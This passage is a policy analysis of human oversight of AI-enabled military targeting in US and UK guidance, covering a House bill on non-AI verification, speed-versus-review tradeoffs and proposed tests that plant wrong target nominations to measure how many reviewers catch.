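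In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, British defence scientists Boardman and McNeish set out six dimensions of human control that a NATO research team developed. One is whether people have enough time to take in information, decide and change what the system does. Another is whether they understand the system well enough to judge the quality and origin of its information. Boardman and McNeish use "nominal human control" for cases where a person is present but lacks the time, understanding or ability to affect the outcome.

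The paper is research and does not state British policy. Neither JSP 936 nor the American directive sets a minimum review time. Just Security found the same gap in the Senate bills, which would require human control without specifying how much time or independence that control requires.

A single minimum review time would be hard to set, because ten seconds may be plenty for a tank in an empty desert and an hour may be too little for a building in a city. A rule could instead limit how many target nominations one person handles in an hour, and a commander could meet that limit by adding staff.

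### Checking targets with a source other than AI

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026) would require commanders or operators, for five years after enactment, to verify any target of an autonomous weapon or "artificial intelligence-enabled system" with a "secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". Missile defences would be exempt. Representatives Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs introduced the bill in July. The House referred it to its Armed Services Committee, and it had not become law by early December.

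The bill seems to cover software that only nominates targets. It applies to any use of force "involving" an AI-enabled system, and a strike on a target that Maven nominated would fit that wording. But the bill does not define an AI-enabled system. The press release *Barrett, Beyer, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Require Human Oversight* (Office of Rep. Tom Barrett, 2026) describes the bill as covering AI-enabled *weapon* systems, which the Pentagon could cite in favour of a narrower reading.

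Axios described the check as using a "non-AI source", but the bill's wording is looser and excludes data only if AI generated them "exclusively". An AI-written summary that an officer had corrected by hand might pass. The phrase can also be read as requiring only the "data" to come partly from something other than AI, which would allow any "secondary source", including a second model. The sponsors surely didn't intend that, and a small change to the wording would rule it out.

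The more serious problem is that a source may not be independent even if it doesn't use AI. The table lists some ways to verify a detector's finding, using the example of a launcher in drone video.

| Second source | Passes the bill's test? | Would it expose the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| The same video, watched by a person | Arguable, since it is not a new source | Perhaps, but it adds no new evidence |
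| An analyst's report based on an earlier AI detection | Probably | No, it may repeat the same mistake |
| An old database entry written by a person | Yes | Only if it is still accurate |
| A new satellite photograph, labelled by a second model | Arguable | Perhaps, unless both models have the same weakness |
| A new satellite photograph, examined by a person | Yes | Quite likely |

In the case of the school in Minab, a decade-old photograph and a database entry written by people would both have passed the bill's test, and both could have confirmed the wrong target. AI software that compared the old photograph with a recent image might have exposed the mistake. For errors like this, the age and origin of the evidence matter more than whether AI produced it.

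The benefit of a second source depends almost entirely on its independence. In the running example, 70 wrong nominations and 855 correct ones get past the reviewers. If an independent source confirms 20% of the wrong nominations and 90% of the correct ones, 14 wrong and about 770 correct nominations remain. If the source mostly repeats the original information, and so confirms 90% of the wrong nominations and all of the correct ones, 63 wrong nominations remain, although the commander would have complied with the law in both cases.

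Still, one strength of the bill is that it requires commanders or operators to check each target before a strike, whereas the American directive and JSP 936 mostly require a property of the system or a step in its design. The check could also catch a change in a building's use, which explanations and confidence scores can't reveal. It would be much stronger if the bill replaced "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence" with a requirement for recent evidence that did not contribute to the nomination.

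Under the bill, the Pentagon would also report, within a year, how far the new procedures had "prevented or delayed" the use of force. That would record the operational burden of checking, but it would not separate good strikes that a check delayed from wrong ones that it stopped. For example, a check that stopped an attack on a school and one that let a launcher escape would both count as preventing the use of force.

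### The dispute over speed

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports their concern that people have less time to intervene as AI does more to identify and recommend targets. Five witnesses, including representatives of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch, spoke the same day at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), whose notice also raised concerns about the erosion of human control.

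Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June, after the President ordered a quick revision of the weapons directive. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement.

The pace of the Iran war gives these concerns some support. Just Security cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's AI chief that work involving Maven and xAI's chatbot Grok helped to send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or about one target every three minutes. The review also reports that the 1,000 targets of the first day were ten times as many as the military could have processed before Maven. But these figures don't measure how long anyone spent on a particular target, because they are averages for a whole campaign, many people worked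 in parallel, and planners may have studied some targets for months.

The military case for speed is strong. Officers often describe combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop, in which the faster side gains an advantage. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told the Oregon broadcaster KTVZ that AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders will have to go through this loop. Retired general Joseph Votel supports using AI in target selection because it can search huge amounts of data much faster than people can, according to Task & Purpose. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Hegseth named "targeting cycles" among AI's advantages when he spoke to senators in the spring.

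Some who want tighter rules accept much of this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report that calls for urgent policy attention to autonomous weapons, says there is a serious case for military autonomy and that faster decisions materially affect tactical outcomes. Boardman and McNeish also accept that real-time supervision is sometimes impossible, for instance when a point defence must react to an incoming attack. People can then control the system only in advance, by limiting where, when and against what it may act. The House bill's exemption for missile defence reflects the same problem.

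Delay can lead to deaths as well as missed targets, since a missile launcher that escapes may fire again. In a simple model, launchers leave their positions at random after an average of 20 minutes, so the share that remains after *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/20). About 39% of the launchers present at the start of a ten-minute check would leave before it ended. A commander could reasonably reject a rule with this effect, even if it also prevented some wrong strikes.

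Buildings don't move, so applying the same ten-minute check to a naval headquarters would usually lose nothing. The school in Minab, for example, had stood on its site for years. Speed is therefore little reason to skip an independent check on a fixed target, unless people or equipment inside are about to leave. A rule that distinguished fixed targets from moving ones would avoid most of the military disadvantage of delay while covering cases like Minab.

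The labour is also manageable for such targets. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, which seven analysts on duty at a time could finish in a day. They would need recent images, and a shortage of satellites or drones to take them might be a tighter limit than the number of analysts.

Faster software could free up time for these checks. The Pentagon's AI chief has said that Maven replaced a process in which people moved detections by hand through eight or nine systems, according to KTVZ. A commander can use the time saved to examine each target more carefully or to attack more targets, and neither the American directive nor JSP 936 reserves any of it for the reviewer.

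## How the requirements are turned into tests

A system can't be tested directly against a principle such as "operators must understand the system". To turn the principle into an acceptance test, which a system has to pass before a force takes delivery, someone has to choose a measure, the conditions for measuring it and a pass mark. American and British guidance now names several useful measures but leaves almost all pass marks to individual projects.

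### The American order to write testable requirements

In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense tells the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Chief Digital and AI Officer to work together on "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the five AI ethical principles. One of the five, traceability, requires relevant personnel to understand the technology, so a finished set should include at least one test of that understanding.

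The order has no deadline, and nearly four years later no public list of such requirements appears to exist. Another clause has the Under Secretary oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, which is the closest the directive comes to calling for pass marks. But that clause deals with research priorities, and the thresholds apply to the weapon's performance, not its operator's.

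The two officials are also no longer equals. In August 2025, Deputy Secretary Feinberg moved the Chief Digital and AI Officer, who had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, under the Under Secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). A single chain of command might speed up the work, but the move's stated aim was to drive AI adoption, which gives nobody a strong reason to write tests that products could fail.

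### The toolkit and the test manuals

The nearest public answer to the directive's order is the Responsible AI Toolkit, which CDAO released in 2023. The US Department of Defense's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* describes the toolkit's central exercise, a six-stage assessment called SHIELD. Teams identify a project's risks with the help of a companion guide, DAGR, describe them in short factual "statements of concern", and then plan how to reduce them.

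For a launcher detector, a statement of concern might be "Analysts accept detections without checking them". This is the right concern, but a team could respond by measuring how many mistakes analysts catch or by adding a slide to a training course. CDAO says the toolkit helps users ensure that products meet "performance goals and risk tolerance", and each team seems to be responsible for defining both.

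*DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024) presents assurance for troops and their commanders as a main benefit of responsible AI. Johnson was the toolkit's chief architect. A commander would surely get more assurance from a measured error rate than from a completed assessment.

The toolkit is still in use. On an earlier web page, CDAO called it a "minimum viable product" that would help teams address risks and "ethical considerations". On the later page, CDAO dropped both phrases but kept the reference to the ethical principles and promised further updates. Both pages offer the toolkit at security levels IL2 and IL5, which cover only unclassified material. This fits the Marine Corps' complaint that classified systems lacked such tools.

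CDAO also has a framework for testing human-systems integration, the discipline of fitting equipment to the people who use it. Testers in this field commonly measure workload, usability and situational awareness. CDAO still lists the framework on its testing page and describes it as offering things to consider in a test strategy, which sounds more like a checklist than a set of pass marks.

*DoD Manual 5000.101*, from the US Department of Defense, is the most demanding American text. It governs operational testing, which tests a finished system under realistic conditions. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and appears to be still in force. The manual covers AI-enabled systems that the department buys through its acquisition system, and it defines an AI-enabled system as any software, hardware or tool that uses AI. Maven is now a program of record, so the manual probably covers its detectors,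 though Directive 3000.09 probably does not.

The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures mature. A conversational system that ranks potential targets can therefore reach analysts without going through the manual's tests.

Under the manual, testers must evaluate several things that bear on a reviewer:

- interpretability, or how far people can interpret the model's decisions;
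- how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope;
- "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system";
- users' ability to recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent unintended outcomes.

The third item is close to a trust rating and has all the same weaknesses. The fourth comes nearest to a wrong-nomination rejection rate, but it depends on what counts as unexpected. If everybody knows that a detector is wrong 10% of the time, the wording allows a programme office to say that a wrong nomination is expected and a tester to reply that the particular mistake was not.

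The manual names accuracy, precision and recall as measures for the model itself. Precision is the share of the model's positive classifications that are correct, which is 90% for the hypothetical system that nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong. None of the three measures involves a reviewer, and none shows whether classifications scored 0.90 are correct 90% of the time. Testers could add calibration and discrimination, because the manual allows extra measures that suit the mission. It sets no pass marks and refers instead to each programme's own performance requirements.

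Developmental testing, which finds faults while engineers can still fix them cheaply, has separate guidance. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the areas to test. The department followed it in September 2025 with a guidebook for autonomous systems, which lists Directive 3000.09 among the policies that apply (US Department of Defense, 2025).

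The army has tried to measure calibrated trust. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Short, Cady and colleagues, describes work on test standards for AI-enabled armaments that drew on more than 80 soldiers in table-top exercises, simulations and force-on-force events. But a soldier whose trust matched a detector's performance exactly might still not know which detections to reject.

Testers still rarely evaluate people and machines together. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argue in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testers have focused on whether the equipment performs reliably and neglected how its integration with operators may affect performance.

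### A targeting system on paper

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined what a real programme office would get from all this guidance. They took an invented targeting system, which combines imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, through the planning phase of the Pentagon's main route for buying software. For comparison, they did the same with a conventional flight-planning program.

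They rated the guidance on testing "explicit", their highest grade, but only because CDAO's supplementary guidance fills gaps in the core rules. The supplements cover performance criteria for systems whose behaviour varies and ways to map where a system works. A programme office that overlooked them could test a detector as if it were ordinary software that always gives the same answer.

Human oversight got only a "partial" rating. The core rules for buying software do not require an oversight plan or a review at which somebody checks that people can supervise the system. A programme manager who wanted to measure overreliance would have to think of it without prompting. (One person did all the rating, so these are an informed practitioner's judgments and not independent measurements.)

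### Cuts to the operational test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation issued the manual and oversees its use. In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered the director's office to shrink from 94 people to about 45. The armed services' own agencies run operational tests, so the cut did not abolish any test in the manual.

Halving the office's staff reduces outside scrutiny. Under Directive 3000.09, the director approves test plans for major weapon programmes and judges whether the weapons have met the standards for realistic testing. Under the manual, the director also approves exceptions for systems on an oversight list. The smaller office has less time to notice when a test plan measures reviewers only by questionnaire. This matters more because the manual sets no pass marks, so much depends on the judgment of whoever reads the plan.

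### NATO's certification standard

NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a responsible AI certification standard in February 2023 and planned to finish it by the end of that year. The standard was still under development in November 2024, and NATO appears not to have published a finished version by early December 2026.

A certificate that included results for reviewers as well as for the model could be very useful to an ally who receives nominations from another country's system. Until the standard is published, outsiders cannot tell whether it will require results for reviewers.

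### Assurance in Britain

Britain relies on assurance, which the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes as gathering evidence and structuring it into a logical argument. A project team argues that its system is good enough, and the people who own the risk decide whether they believe the argument. The team can include a rejection rate in its argument but doesn't have to.

Under JSP 936, a team can include a numerical pass mark in the acceptance criteria for users' needs. "Reviewers must be able to catch wrong nominations" is clearly such a need. The team chooses the measure and the pass mark.

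Each of 17 organisations within the ministry has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who sits above the project teams and submits a yearly assurance statement backed by auditable evidence. These officers check that their organisation has suitable processes, but they do not test or certify individual systems. The army could therefore submit a sound statement in a year when nobody measured how often analysts corrected a particular detector.

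In *Laying the Groundwork*, the first report to draw these statements together, the UK Ministry of Defence calls its implementation of responsible AI "formative" and acknowledges that it has not finished turning policy into guidance for specific uses. Every statement mentioned a shortage of qualified people, which the ministry considers the biggest challenge. Imperial College London likewise found that British defence and security bodies lack the staff and infrastructure to assure AI on a large scale.

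The ministry's Defence AI Centre has since published an AI Practitioner's Handbook. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook follows a system's life cycle and indicates how the ministry expects suppliers to design AI and provide evidence for it. The handbook uses model cards and system cards, which are short standard documents that describe what a model or system does and how well it does it. These cards would be a suitable place to report calibration results and reviewers' error rates, if a team had collected them.

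In June 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow published *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, a study of the difficulties of applying JSP 936. They worked through the directive's requirements and found eight areas of difficulty, according to the abstract quoted in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. One is whether the evidence and argument are adequate. The British approach sets no pass mark, so a team cannot easily tell when it has enough evidence. The study reviewed the text and did not observe projects, so it identifies where teams are likely to struggle but not how often.

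Contracts have the same gap. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that JSP 936 requires teams to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate" and to continue assurance when a model changes, but that these duties have not yet become concrete contract terms. Until they do, a supplier can't be in breach of contract for neglecting them.

The Defence AI Centre also has an AI Model Arena, which went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. Trials of models alone can compare detectors on accuracy or calibration, but the ministry would also have to have trained analysts use the detectors to measure rejection rates.

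| Guidance | Nearest measure for a reviewer | Pass mark | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Toolkit | Risks that the team identifies | Apparently left to the team | In use, under revision |
| CDAO human-systems framework | Considerations for testing people with the system | None apparent | Still listed |
| DoD Manual 5000.101 | Whether users can interpret the system and catch unexpected behaviour | Left to the programme | Apparently in force |
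| 2025 developmental guidebook | Calibrated trust | None apparent | Apparently current |
| NATO certification standard | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently unpublished |
| JSP 936 assurance | Whatever the team's argument relies on | Left to the team | In force |
| AI Practitioner's Handbook | Results on model and system cards | None apparent | Apparently current |

### What a testable display requirement would contain

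A requirement for a targeting display could be short. The table gives one example, with invented numbers that a programme would need to replace.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Calibration | In each operating condition, the share of nominations that are right is within 5 percentage points of their average score |
| Discrimination | In each operating condition, a right nomination outscores a wrong one at least 80% of the time |
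| Wrong-nomination rejection rate | Trained reviewers working at normal speed reject at least 80% of planted wrong nominations |
| False rejection rate | The same reviewers reject no more than 10% of correct nominations |
| Retesting | Testers repeat the trial after a model update or a move to new conditions |

The words "in each operating condition" can change whether a model passes. In the earlier weather example, 10% of nominations are wrong overall, but 30% are wrong in snow. A model that scores every nomination at 0.90 would pass a pooled calibration test while overstating its accuracy in snow by 20 points.

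Pooling weather conditions can also inflate measured discrimination. If the model scores every clear-weather nomination at 0.95 and every snowy one at 0.70, its overall discrimination is about 0.72. But within each condition all the scores are the same, so discrimination is only 0.5 and the reviewer learns nothing from the score beyond what the weather was.

These two tests need labelled images but no reviewers, so they are fairly cheap. Testers need about 140 nominations to measure a share near 90% to within 5 points either way. Repeating this for each of five score bands under each of four operating conditions takes about 2,800 labelled nominations.

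### Planting wrong nominations

Measuring the two error rates takes people, and testers have to know the right answers. They can arrange this by planting wrong nominations, roughly as follows:

1. Testers assemble nominations from past imagery or exercises in which they know what each object was.
2. They mix in wrong nominations, at about the rate they expect in service.
3. Trained reviewers work through the whole set with the real software, at the normal pace, without knowing which nominations are wrong.
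4. Testers count how many wrong nominations the reviewers reject, and how many correct ones.

Airport security already uses the idea. X-ray machines insert pictures of fictional weapons into images of real bags and record whether the screener notices.

The US Department of Defense manual requires an independent test dataset that developers never see, and the dataset has to allow for "spurious or erroneous inputs". American testers could therefore run a trial with planted errors without waiting for a new policy.

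The mix of planted errors can decide the test result. Suppose reviewers reject 95% of lorries mislabelled as launchers but only 20% of buildings that have changed use since the last photograph. The overall rejection rate is 80% if four-fifths of the planted errors are lorries, but 35% if four-fifths are buildings. Testers should report the rate for each kind of error separately, because otherwise a unit could pass comfortably and still miss the kind that occurred at the school in Minab.

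The share of nominations with planted errors also affects the result, because people tend to miss things that seldom appear. A trial in which half of the nominations are wrong would probably make reviewers look better than they are. A realistic 10% gives a fairer result but requires ten nominations for every planted error.

### How many planted errors a test needs

The calculation is simplest if each review is independent of the others. If reviewers reject a share *p* of wrong nominations, the chance that they reject all of *n* planted ones is *p*^*n*. At a true rate of 80%, the chance of rejecting 14 out of 14 is 0.8^14, or 4.4%, so a perfect result on 14 planted errors supports a rate of at least 80% with 95% confidence. Thirteen are not quite enough, because 0.8^13 is 5.5%. Supporting a rate of at least 90% with the same confidence requires a perfect result on 29 planted errors, and a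 rate of at least 95% requires 59.

A test with only 14 planted errors would fail most good teams if they had to reject every one. Reviewers whose true rejection rate is 90%, well above the pass mark, would reject all 14 only 23% of the time. A larger trial can allow some misses. With 82 planted errors and up to 10 misses allowed, a team at 80% would still pass less than 5% of the time, while a team at 90% would pass about 80% of the time. If one nomination in ten is wrong and each takes 72 seconds to review, the larger trial would require about 16 hours of reviewing, divided among the participants.

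A pass mark does not reveal whether an explanation or a confidence score helped. For that, testers need to compare two displays. The approximate number of planted errors for each display is

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rejection rates. The factor 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. For a rise from 60% to 75%, the formula gives about 150 planted errors for each display.

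If one nomination in ten contains a planted error, each display needs 1,500 nominations. Twenty reviewers working about three hours each could finish both sets. The 1,350 correct nominations in each set would also be enough to estimate a false rejection rate of 5% to within about 1.2 percentage points, so the trial could be used to check whether the display had merely made reviewers more suspicious. Smaller improvements require far more planted errors to detect, with nearly 1,500 per display needed for a rise from 60% to 65%.

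One person's verdicts are not independent of each other because some reviewers catch more errors than others, so 15 verdicts from one person contain less information than one verdict from each of 15 people. A common correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of planted errors each person sees and *r* measures how similar one person's results are to each other. With 15 errors per person and an *r* of 0.1, the factor is 2.4, which raises the required sample from 150 planted errors to 360. Having each reviewer use both displays, with different images and in random order, offsets some of this increase because each person's results on one display are compared with their own results on the other.

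Planting errors in live operations would be even more realistic, but the software would have to withdraw each planted nomination before it reached the artillery's command system. A failure to do so could send a shell to a location the testers had made up, so it seems better to start with exercises and replays of old imagery.

### Objections to fixed thresholds

One objection is that thresholds become outdated. CSIS notes that a system that tested well can fail six months into use. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that agentic systems, which plan and carry out several steps by themselves, challenge the usual assumptions that a system's behaviour is bounded and repeatable and that test evidence stays current. A pass mark written for a detector in 2026 may not suit the system that replaces it.

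That is a good argument against writing a permanent number into a directive, but a weaker one against measuring the rejection rate. The rate makes sense for any system that submits targets to a person for approval, however the system works internally. Testers can repeat the trial after an update, and 16 hours of reviewing is not much for a system that an entire command relies on. If systems start to act under human monitoring, as the 2026 joint targeting doctrine foresees, testers would instead have to count how many wrong actions people interrupt in time.

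The tests can also be gamed. A supplier might tune its model to the planted errors, but a hidden test set that testers keep renewing makes this much harder. A unit might try to pass by rejecting nearly everything, which measuring false rejections prevents. Reviewers who know they are in a trial will also be more careful than on an ordinary night shift. This is harder to prevent, so the results should be treated as an upper estimate of how reviewers perform in service. All of these defences depend on independent testers, and the Pentagon now has fewer people to oversee them.

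The hardest objection is that no single threshold fits every use. Suppose one system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 nominations and its reviewers reject 80% of the errors, while another is wrong in only 20 and its reviewers reject 30%. A test that requires reviewers to reject 80% of errors would pass the first system, which lets through 20 wrong targets, and fail the second, which lets through 14. A sensible requirement might therefore also limit wrong approvals per 1,000 nominations. Even that limit should probably vary with the risk to civilians.

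Governments often respond to this problem by keeping requirements general. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) examined 37 British and EU documents on AI assurance for public services and found that they call for testing but leave the measures and thresholds to providers. In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence explains such flexibility by saying that it wants staff to "learn by doing" so that the rules do not inadvertently hinder research and development.

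Lugo and Davis argue instead that AI needs more prescriptive guidance than conventional software because good practice is still immature. If the rules don't mention a control, the government has to know to ask for it. If it doesn't ask, programmes tend to use the contractor's approach.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes that US defence programmes organise their evidence around explicit claims about each system. A targeting programme could claim that trained reviewers reject at least 80% of planted wrong nominations in snow and no more than 10% of correct ones. Policy would then require every programme to measure both rates, and the official who accepts the risk would choose the thresholds for that use.

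The official would have to choose the pass marks before the trial, though, because a programme that sets them after seeing the results will nearly always pass.
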